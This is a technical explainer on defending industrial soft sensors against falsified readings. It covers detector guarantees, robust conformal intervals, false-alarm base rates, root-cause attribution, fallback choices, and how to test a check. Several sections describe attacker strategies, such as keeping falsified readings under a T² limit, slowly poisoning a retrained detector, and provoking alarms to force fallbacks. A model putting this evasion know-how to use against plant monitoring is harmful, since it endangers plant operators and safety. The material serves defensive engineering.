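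The second classifier uses the detector's answer whenever the detector accepts the image. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 for one that the detector accepts, and returns that image's class. The search always succeeds, because the clean original is within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. The image it finds is at most ε/2 from the altered image, so it is at most ε from the original, and every accepted image within that distance gets the right class.

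Searching all nearby images would take far too long in practice, so the construction is mainly useful for judging claims about detectors. Tramèr compared the reported results of 14 published detectors at size ε with those of the best known robust classifiers at ε/2. Twelve of the detectors' results implied a classifier far better than any that existed. One detector for small photographs reportedly handled 75 percent of images correctly under changes of size 2.9. This implies a classifier that is right 75 percent of the time at size 1.45, but the best one was right only 30 percent of the time. Another detector reportedly worked well on handwritten digits under changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, which would let an attacker replace one digit with another.

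The comparison doesn't prove that the 12 claims are false, since a very slow classifier might be much better than a fast one. Tramèr doubts this, because a lack of training data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power, and the construction adds no data. A more likely explanation is that most of the designers tested only fixed attacks that ignored the detector. The results that researchers had proved fit the theory well. The best certified classifier was correct for 39 percent of images under changes of up to 4/255, and a certified detector achieved 37 percent at 8/255.

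### The same argument for a soft sensor

A similar result holds for regression. The derivation here is original. Suppose a check accepts every clean input, and every input within ε of a clean one either triggers a warning or gives an estimate within a tolerance τ of the true quantity. For a new input that may be manipulated, engineers search within ε/2 for any accepted input and use its estimate. If the new input is within ε/2 of the clean one, then

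distance from clean input to accepted input ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

so the estimate is within τ of the truth.

For example, suppose a supplier promises that a check catches every change of up to 2 degrees that would shift a purity estimate by more than 0.1 percentage points. If that is true, there must be a soft sensor whose estimate stays within 0.1 points under any falsification of up to 1 degree. A buyer who doubts that such a sensor exists should also doubt the supplier's promise. However, unlike image classifiers, soft sensors have no long public record of robust models to compare with.

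The search is slow when the check is a neural network. But with a T² limit, the accepted region is an ellipsoid, so a computer can find the nearest point in it almost instantly.

Distance can also mean the number of falsified readings. Suppose three accurate thermometers measure the same temperature, and the check accepts their readings only if all three agree. It detects any falsification of one or two readings. By the same argument, it must be possible to correct one false reading, and changing it to match the other two does so. With only two thermometers, disagreement shows that one reading is false but not which one. The argument does not guarantee a correction in that case, because it covers only half as many false readings as the check can detect, and half of one is less than a whole reading.

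For some soft sensors, nobody can prove that a check catches every harmful manipulation, because familiar inputs can have very different true values. For the soft sensor that adds the readings of the two neighbouring thermometers, replacing (0, 0) with (1, 1) moves the input a distance of 1.41 and causes an error of 2. A check that accepts both inputs therefore can't guarantee that errors stay below 2 for changes of that size.

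None of this rules out a check that catches most manipulations, one that also uses information from outside the input vector, or a method that replaces the worst case with probabilities. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) takes the last approach and assumes a distribution of possible attacks. One version of its defence weights each training input by how likely the attack was to turn it into the observed vector, then averages the model's predictions for those inputs. This is similar to the search above but more practical, though it depends on the assumed attacks being realistic.

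### Guaranteed limits for Gaussian processes

*Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes* (Patanè, Blaas and colleagues, 2021) gives a method for calculating limits on a Gaussian process's estimate and variance that hold throughout a region of input space. The estimate is a weighted sum of kernel values, one for each training input. Within a small box of possible inputs, each kernel value lies between two simpler functions, and adding these up gives an upper and a lower limit for the estimate.

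The limits are loose for a large box, so the method splits the box and repeats the calculation on each part. Engineers can stop at any point and still have valid limits, or continue until the limits are as precise as they want. Patanè and colleagues tested the method on artificial data, emails and images.

For regression, they call a model robust at an input x* if

|estimate at x − estimate at x*| ≤ δ for every x in the region

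This definition leaves out the variance. It therefore counts inputs that a variance check would reject, and can make the possible bias look larger than it is. But their method also gives limits on the variance, so engineers could combine the two:

1. Divide the possible readings into boxes.
2. Discard every box in which even the lowest possible variance is above the warning threshold.
3. Find the highest possible estimate in the remaining boxes and subtract the current estimate.

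The result is a guaranteed ceiling on the undetected upward bias. The discarding step needs the lowest variance in each box, but finding it exactly is NP-hard, so Patanè and colleagues calculate a safe underestimate. The method may then keep a box that engineers could have discarded, which raises the ceiling but leaves it valid.

The earlier Gaussian process, with training inputs at 0 and 1 and laboratory values of 0 and 2, now has a length scale of 3. The true reading is 0, for which the model estimates 0.15. Range limits restrict the reading to between 0 and 4, and the variance threshold is 0.05.

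| Readings | Lowest variance | Highest estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.006 | 1.84 | keep |
| 1 to 2 | 0.009 | 3.16 | keep |
| 2 to 3 | 0.055 | 3.75 | discard |
| 3 to 4 | 0.20 | 3.77 | discard |

Without the variance check, the bias could reach 3.62. The first division into boxes lowers this upper bound to 3.01, and further splitting lowers it to 2.94. The highest estimate at a training input gives a lower bound, by the earlier argument about past inputs, which is 1.69 here. Engineers could calculate both bounds for a real soft sensor and know that the largest undetected bias lies between them.

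The main obstacle is the number of boxes. With eleven inputs, halving every range once gives 2,048 boxes, and halving each again gives about 4 million. The method can ignore boxes whose highest estimate is below one it has already found, but computing a precise ceiling may still take too long.

Guarantees for other regression models are less developed. *Robustly Reliable Learning for Regression* (2026) describes the problem as largely unexplored and recommends guaranteeing a range of values because guaranteeing an exact value is practically impossible. One general method is randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to the input many times and combines the resulting predictions. In *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, Zhang and Frank (2026) used the slope of the smoothed model to prove tighter limits for this method, which they tested on rotated images of digits.

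### When only a few readings can change

A limit on the size of each change poorly describes an attacker who controls two instruments and can make them show any value. *Adversarial vulnerability bounds for Gaussian process classification* (Smith, Grosse and colleagues, 2023) therefore limits the number of altered inputs instead. Its bound holds for every starting point in the allowed ranges, including inputs the model has not yet received.

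For each input, they calculate an upper limit on how far changing it alone could move the classifier's hidden score. Changing several inputs at once has the same effect as changing them one after another, so their combined effect is at most the sum of their limits. If the three largest limits for a soft sensor were 1.5, 1.0 and 0.6, two false readings could cause a bias of at most 2.5. A bias of 2.8 would require at least three false readings.

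In a 2019 preprint, Smith and colleagues gave an example with three inputs. The hidden score had to change by 3.97 to move from a confident prediction of one class to a confident prediction of the other. They proved that altering two inputs could change the score by at most 3.94, so an attacker would need to alter all three. The limit was fairly tight, since the largest change among a million two-input alterations was 3.49. For small images of the digits 3 and 5, they proved that an attacker would have to alter at least three pixels.

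Smith and colleagues also ignore the variance. This is safe in a classifier, because variance only moves the predicted probabilities closer to 50 percent. A soft sensor's estimate is the mean, so the same kind of bound would apply directly. However, it would also cover inputs that a variance check rejects. The bound also becomes looser as training data are added. Smith and colleagues reduced this problem by replacing the training data with at most about 30 representative points, which may be too few for a complicated process.

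### What conformal prediction assumes

Conformal prediction puts an interval around each estimate and guarantees how often the interval contains the true value. Engineers set aside some samples with laboratory values and record the size of the soft sensor's error on each. To reach a target of 90 percent with 99 such samples, they extend the interval above and below the estimate by the 90th smallest error. The method works with any model and doesn't require normally distributed errors.

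The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new sample could equally well have come at any position among the held-out ones. Its error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it is among the 90 smallest at least 90 percent of the time. Drift and new operating conditions break this assumption in a plant, and manipulation breaks it more seriously because an attacker chooses the input for its large error.

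A simple conformal interval moves with the estimate under manipulation but keeps its width, so an operator who watches only the width would see no change. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so a 90 percent interval extends 1.64 in each direction. A bias of 1 reduces its coverage to 74 percent, a bias of 2 to 36 percent and a bias of 3 to 9 percent.

The guarantee is also an average over all inputs. If someone falsifies one input in a thousand, overall coverage can fall by at most 0.1 percentage points, even if the interval misses the true value for every falsified input. In *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025) constructed intervals for a mixed case in which every sample may move slightly and a small fraction may move arbitrarily far. If 5 percent of inputs may change arbitrarily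 and the rest stay the same, a plant could aim for 95 percent coverage and still have 90 percent overall. But all the falsified inputs could be among the 10 percent that the intervals miss.

### What robust intervals cost

Robust conformal methods restore the guarantee for every manipulation up to a chosen size. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first one that covers regression. The method uses neural-network verification, which calculates limits that a network's output is guaranteed to stay within for all inputs within a given distance.

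One version applies verification to each new input. It finds the model's lowest and highest outputs for inputs within distance ε of the new one and widens the interval to include both. The clean input must be within that distance, so the wider interval contains the whole ordinary interval for the clean input. The other version calculates the worst possible error for each held-out sample and bases the interval on those larger errors. It needs no verification when the model is in use, but engineers must recalibrate it to change ε.

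Jeary and colleagues tested both on three simulated tasks in which agents move around a plane and a model predicts their total reward. With changes of at most 0.04 per input and a target of 90 percent, the results were:

| Task | Ordinary: coverage (%) | Ordinary: length | New input verified: coverage (%) | New input verified: length | Calibration verified: coverage (%) | Calibration verified: length |
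|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | 74.5 | 0.490 | 98.5 | 0.855 | 96.6 | 0.806 |
| Spread | 76.8 | 0.612 | 99.1 | 0.992 | 97.7 | 1.054 |
| Push | 84.1 | 0.652 | 96.1 | 0.800 | 92.4 | 0.795 |

The robust intervals were 22 to 74 percent longer than the ordinary ones. For changes of at most 0.01, they were 5 to 26 percent longer. Their coverage was above the target because they allow for the worst possible attack, while the test used a simple one-step attack. The ordinary intervals hardly changed in length as the attack grew, even as their coverage fell. On the Adversary task, coverage fell from 87.1 to 74.5 percent between the smallest and largest attacks, while the length rose only from 0.480 to 0.490.

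The extra width depends mainly on how sensitive the soft sensor is to its inputs. For a linear soft sensor, each side of the interval grows by ε times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that intervals stay close to their ordinary width if the regression model is already robust, but have to widen if it isn't. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) applies this idea by using networks whose output can't change faster than a fixed rate. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) criticises worst-case methods for producing excessively large intervals.

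Another approach adds random noise to every input. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, showed that a single noisy copy of each input is enough. For normal noise with standard deviation σ and manipulations of size up to r,

guaranteed coverage = Φ(Φ⁻¹(nominal coverage) − r/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the nominal coverage is the level engineers aim for during calibration. To guarantee 90 percent, they have to aim for 96.3 percent when r is half of σ, 98.9 percent when r equals σ, and 99.95 percent when r is twice σ. The attacker must also be unable to predict the noise.

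Such high levels require many laboratory values. With n values, the highest level that gives a finite interval is n ÷ (n + 1). Even if the depropanizer's engineers used all 181 laboratory values for calibration, they could guarantee 90 percent coverage only for manipulations up to about 1.26σ. Larger noise would extend that range but make the estimates less accurate.

The proof covers regression, but Zargarbashi and colleagues tested the method only on images. They appear to have used about 200 calibration images. When r equalled σ, the average answer contained 4.2 of the ten possible classes. When r was about 1.5 times σ, it contained all ten and so gave no information. The formula predicts this failure for a calibration set of that size.

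A robust interval could become equally uninformative for a soft sensor if the T² limit were the only restriction on the attacker. For the sum of the two thermometers, accepted estimates range from −5.92 to 5.92. An attacker who controls both readings could have started from any estimate in that range, so the guaranteed interval would have to cover the whole range, plus the soft sensor's ordinary error, whatever the thermometers showed.

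Protected readings allow a much narrower interval. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) applies this principle to network traffic by computing the score from a representation that the attack can't change. The original guarantee then holds exactly, without widening the interval to allow for manipulation. If the second thermometer is protected, a plant could estimate the sum from that reading alone. With normally distributed readings and no other error, the 90 percent interval would extend 0.72 in each direction, however badly someone falsified the first thermometer. The estimates would be less accurate when nobody is tampering, because the plant would never use the first reading.

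## What should an operator do with the warning?

Most warnings will be false, even from a good check, because manipulation is rare. Suppose a soft sensor gives one estimate a minute, or 525,600 a year. A false-alarm rate of 1 percent then produces about 5,256 false alarms a year, or 14 a day. If someone manipulates the readings for 60 minutes that year and the check flags 95 percent of those minutes, the operator gets 57 true alarms, about 1 percent of all alarms.

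Better detection would barely help, since catching all 60 minutes would add only three true alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent would make about 10 percent of alarms true, and making half of them true would require a rate of about 0.011 percent. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) made the same argument about computer networks and concluded that the false-alarm rate is a detector's limiting factor. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), most machine-learning intrusion detectors still have false-alarm rates of around 1 percent, and a few reach 0.1 percent.

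### Waiting for more evidence

Manipulated inputs usually occur in consecutive minutes, while false warnings may be scattered through the year, so a persistence rule raises an alarm only after several warnings in a row. If false warnings are independent, three in a row occur about once every two years. A manipulation that triggers a warning on 95 percent of inputs would set off this alarm after 3.3 minutes on average.

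But false warnings in a real plant tend to cluster, because an unusual operating condition can last for hours. Suppose each false warning has a 90 percent chance of being followed by another. The same 5,256 warnings then form about 526 runs, of which 426 last at least three minutes, so the operator still gets more than one false alarm a day. Engineers should count alarms on the plant's own continuous record instead of multiplying probabilities.

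A persistence rule is also slow to detect weak manipulations. The cumulative sum described earlier detects them sooner because it counts even scores just below the single-input threshold. The table compares average delays for independent, normally distributed scores. The three-in-a-row rule gives one false alarm every two years, and the cumulative sum gives about one a year.

| Rise in the score, in standard deviations | Inputs flagged one at a time (%) | Delay, three in a row | Delay, cumulative sum |
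|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 23 hours | 23 minutes |
| 2 | 37 | 29 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 4 | 95 | 3 minutes | 4 minutes |

Delays can be much longer when a detector must also allow for weather and changing operations. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Abed (2026), in *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins*, simulated four oil wells with 15 instruments. Their detector tests whether the readings obey physical relations such as mass balance, so it is not one of the three checks. It examines six-hour windows that start an hour apart and raises an alarm after two suspicious windows in a row. With a target of one false alarm every 20 days, the median delay was 1.7 hours for attacks, 7.3 hours for instrument faults and 8.2 hours for weather effects. Many of the simulated attacks were abrupt or changed several sensors together, which probably made them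 quicker to detect.

### Which reading is wrong?

The operator can start by investigating the readings that contributed most to the score. *OperAItor*, for example, ranks variables by their contributions to T² and SPE after it confirms a fault. Brunner and colleagues warn that these rankings suffer from smearing, in which a false reading also raises the contributions of true ones.

This can be misleading with neighbouring thermometers, for example. If they normally rise and fall together and PCA retains only that shared direction, each reading's contribution to SPE is its squared distance from the group's average.

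| Situation | First (%) | Second (%) | Third (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thermometers, first falsified | 50 | 50 | – |
| Three thermometers, first falsified | 67 | 17 | 17 |
| Three thermometers, first and second falsified equally | 17 | 17 | 67 |

With two thermometers, the contributions don't show which one is wrong. With three, they identify a single false reading, but if an attacker changes two equally, the true one looks faulty. A majority vote among the instruments fails in the same way. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, point out that redundant sensors protect against faults but not targeted attacks, because they usually share a location, protection and supplier. A gauge read on site, or a laboratory sample, is therefore better evidence than a neighbouring instrument on the same network.

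More elaborate methods also miss the source. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports that its method's top three candidates included none of the affected components in 14 of 36 attacks on a water-treatment testbed. *Causal Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Security* (2025) cites similarly poor results from a 2024 comparison, which attributed them to timing problems, on–off devices such as valves, and the variety of attacks.

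### Can a known change explain the alarm?

A new feedstock or production rate can make many true readings unusual at once. *Data Quality Over Quantity* (Siang, Elnawawi and colleagues, 2022) describes records and checks that can help an investigator determine whether this has happened. Shift logs show abnormal conditions, maintenance records show which instruments are unreliable, and mass and energy balances can reveal miscalibrated sensors. Control diagrams show whether a recorded value was measured directly or calculated from other readings.

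How a warning develops over time also helps identify its cause. *Distributed dynamic modeling and monitoring for large-scale industrial processes under closed-loop control* (2018) uses one index to measure how far the readings are from their usual levels and another to measure whether they are changing in an unusual way. If the first stays high while the second returns to normal, the method classifies the event as a move to a new operating condition. If both stay high, it reports a fault. But a false reading that shifts once and then stays at its new offset could also let the second index return to normal, so an investigator should still look for a recorded reason for the change.

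An operator who examines the readings thoroughly may still be unable to tell drift, a fault and manipulation apart, because all three can produce the same values. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) gives the example of an alert that a valve is closed while the tank it fills is nearly empty. The alert shows where to look, but not whether the valve or the level sensor is defective, or how an attacker got in.

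Aljumaily and colleagues measured how often a classifier correctly identified the cause of an alarm. It identified 42 percent of attacks at the time of the alarm and 73 percent six hours later. Some errors were unavoidable because the simulation made certain single-sensor faults and attacks look nearly identical. When an attacker kept the readings nearly consistent with the physical relations, the system raised an alarm in 45 percent of cases but identified an attack as the cause in only 2 percent.

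They also compared policies for responding, using illustrative costs and assuming that attacks made up 2 percent of episodes. Sending every alarm to the security team cost an average of 1.59 units per episode, and acting on the most likely cause cost 1.34. Having an analyst review ambiguous cases reduced the cost to 0.81, and waiting six hours before deciding reduced it to 0.74. But these figures don't include any cost for waiting. They estimate that deciding immediately is better if each hour of an ongoing attack does more than about 0.4 to 0.8 percent of the damage of a missed attack. If a wrong estimate can do harm within an hour, the plant should limit how much it relies on the soft sensor without waiting for a better diagnosis.

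### Choosing a fallback

Operators can respond to an alarm before they know its cause, but every response has a downside if the alarm is false. An attacker may also trigger an alarm to provoke that response.

| Response | If the alarm is false | If an attacker provoked it |
|---|---|---|
| Widen the stated interval | Operators keep larger safety margins and waste material or energy | The waste continues as long as the attacker keeps causing alarms |
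| Hold the last estimate | The controller misses real changes in the process | The attacker chooses when the controller stops following the process |
| Rebuild a suspect reading from others | A less accurate value replaces a true one | The replacement may depend on falsified readings |
| Use another measurement | Estimates become slower or less accurate | The plant may come to depend on a source that the attacker also controls |

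Rebuilding the wrong reading can make the estimate worse. Suppose the two neighbouring thermometers, with a correlation of 0.9, should both read 0, and someone falsifies the first to 2. The soft sensor that adds them then has a bias of 2, and T² is 21, well above its limit of 9.21. If the operator suspects the first thermometer, its rebuilt value is 0.9 times the second reading, or 0, and the bias disappears. If the operator suspects the second instead, its rebuilt value is 1.8, which raises the bias to 3.8 but stops the alarm because T² falls to 4.0.

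Holding the last estimate works only if that estimate was correct. By the time a cumulative-sum alarm sounds, the manipulation may already have lasted 23 minutes, so the operator should hold a value from before the score began to rise. Laboratory samples avoid the falsified readings, but the process may have changed by the time the result arrives.

Automatic fallbacks need the same scrutiny. Zong and colleagues designed a layer that corrects a soft sensor's estimates. When signals conflict, the layer reduces its correction or returns to the original model. This limits the harm from a bad correction, but the original model still receives any falsified readings. There is little evidence on how well fallbacks work. In their 2021 review, Brunner and colleagues found very few studies of soft sensors that tolerate faulty inputs, and faults are easier to handle than manipulation.

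A sensible first response therefore causes little disruption and is easy to reverse, such as widening the interval and requesting a laboratory sample. Switching to another source makes more sense once independent evidence supports the alarm, or when acting on a wrong estimate would be dangerous.

### Attacks that raise uncertainty

Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, explain that an attacker can lower a model's uncertainty so that people trust estimates they should question, or raise it so that they disregard good estimates or do needless reviews. Raising it makes the model useless even if its estimates are right. The researchers tested only attacks that lower uncertainty, on image models, and left attacks that raise it to future work.

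Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, tested attacks that raise uncertainty and attacks that lower it on 23 image classifiers. All had undergone adversarial training, which teaches a model to classify altered images correctly. For each image, the researchers searched for small changes that made the entropy of the prediction as high or as low as possible. For models with ten classes, the average gap between the high and low values was 0.34 to 0.92 out of a maximum of 2.30, excluding one model whose result the researchers consider unreliable. For models with a thousand classes, it was 1.35 to 2.27 out of a maximum of 6.91. An attacker could therefore move the uncertainty across 15 to 40 percent of its possible range, on average.

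The 2024 work concludes that adversarial training also protects uncertainty estimates, because small input changes had completely broken the estimates of undefended models in earlier tests. Part of the explanation applies only to classifiers. Their entropy is highest near the boundary between classes, and adversarial training makes it harder to push an image toward that boundary. The tests also measured entropy, whereas a check for manipulation should use epistemic uncertainty.

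An attacker may be able to trigger an alarm on a soft sensor without knowing anything about the model. When both thermometers are at their average, falsifying one by more than 1.32 standard deviations pushes T² over its limit. Retraining the soft sensor can't prevent this, because T² doesn't depend on the model. In Arce's experiments with Bayesian models, raising uncertainty was also easier than lowering it.

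Repeated alarms could also lead staff to loosen the limit. Raising the thermometers' T² limit from 9.21 to 13.8 would cut ordinary false alarms from 1 to 0.1 percent, but it would also raise the largest bias in their sum that could go undetected from 5.92 to 7.25. If the alarms keep involving the same reading, staff could instead treat them as one case and inspect that instrument, leaving the limit unchanged for everything else.

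### Checks that learn from manipulated data

Plants update their models to follow genuine changes, for example by retraining soft sensors on recent data, as Lawrence and colleagues describe. Engineers may also update the applicability-domain check, which is riskier because they can set its limit without laboratory values. They can fit the limit to every input vector, including false ones that nobody has compared with a sample.

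Some update rules are designed to add unfamiliar data to the calibration set. When a new sample is unlike the existing ones, the method in *Dynamic Calibration of Nonlinear Sensors with Time-Drifts and Delays by Bayesian Inference* (2022) uses it to replace the most redundant old sample. This helps a sensor adapt, but if the new sample's readings were false, the model would then treat similar readings as familiar.

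Updating only with samples that pass the check, as *Nonlinear Principal Component Analysis with Random Bernoulli Features for Process Monitoring* (2025) does, isn't enough to keep out manipulated data. Kravchik and colleagues showed this in experiments on artificial signals and data from a water-treatment testbed, assuming that the attacker knew the detector fully. Gradual changes to one sensor passed the detector, entered its training data and led it to accept a falsification it would previously have flagged.

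They also found that lowering the alarm threshold or examining longer sequences of readings made the detector harder to mislead, and the longer sequences reduced its general performance by only a few percent. Running two detectors together, one using short sequences and the other long ones, also helped. For one large falsification of the artificial signals, misleading the pair took 62 altered training samples, compared with 8 and 5 for the detectors separately.

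False training data harm some checks far more than others. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) mixed attack records into the supposedly normal training data of 11 detectors for a water-treatment testbed. They measured performance by the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of warnings that are correct. Adding attack records equal to 1 percent of the training data cut the nearest-neighbour detector's score from 0.848 to 0.335. With up to 10 percent added, PCA's score fell by at most 0.045 and the one-class support vector machine's by at most 0.068.

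The nearest-neighbour detector measured the distance to the fifth-closest training point, so a few similar attack records in the training data are enough to make later attacks of that kind look normal. PCA depends on the pattern of the whole data set, which a few records barely change. Gaussian-process variance probably has the same weakness as the nearest-neighbour score, because it is always low at a training input.

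Engineers can limit this problem by keeping a copy of the check from a period they trust and running it beside the updated one. If only the old copy warns, either the plant has changed or the updated check was fitted to false readings, and someone should find out which before the next update.

### What a fair test must report

Precision, the share of warnings that are right, depends heavily on how common attacks are in the test data. *SoK* (2023), a review of how researchers evaluate industrial intrusion detectors, lists it among the standard measures. In the data that Ozbek and colleagues used, 12 percent of the samples came from attacks. A check with a 95 percent detection rate and a 1 percent false-alarm rate would have a precision of 93 percent on that data, but only about 1 percent in the plant with 60 manipulated minutes a year.

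A useful test of a check should therefore report:

- false alarms per year, after applying any persistence rule, on continuous records that include start-ups, feed changes and instrument faults
- the detection rate at a threshold fixed in advance, using data from a later period than the training data (a random split can put neighbouring minutes in both sets and make the check look better)
- the delay before an alarm, and how large the bias became in that time
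- the largest undetected bias found by an attacker who knows the check, with a list of the readings that attacker could change and the same figure for a simple limit on the estimate
- how often investigators could tell manipulation from drift, faults and operating changes, using only the records they would have at the time
- how the results change after the check retrains on data that may include manipulated inputs
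- what happens to the actual process when the fallback takes over, including after alarms that an attacker provoked.

The test should also examine why the check missed an attack. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026) separates three possible reasons: the model of normal operation is out of date, the attack barely changes the evidence, or the scoring and threshold make poor use of it. Updating the model may fix the first problem, and a better threshold may fix the third. If the attack barely changes the evidence, the plant needs another source of information.
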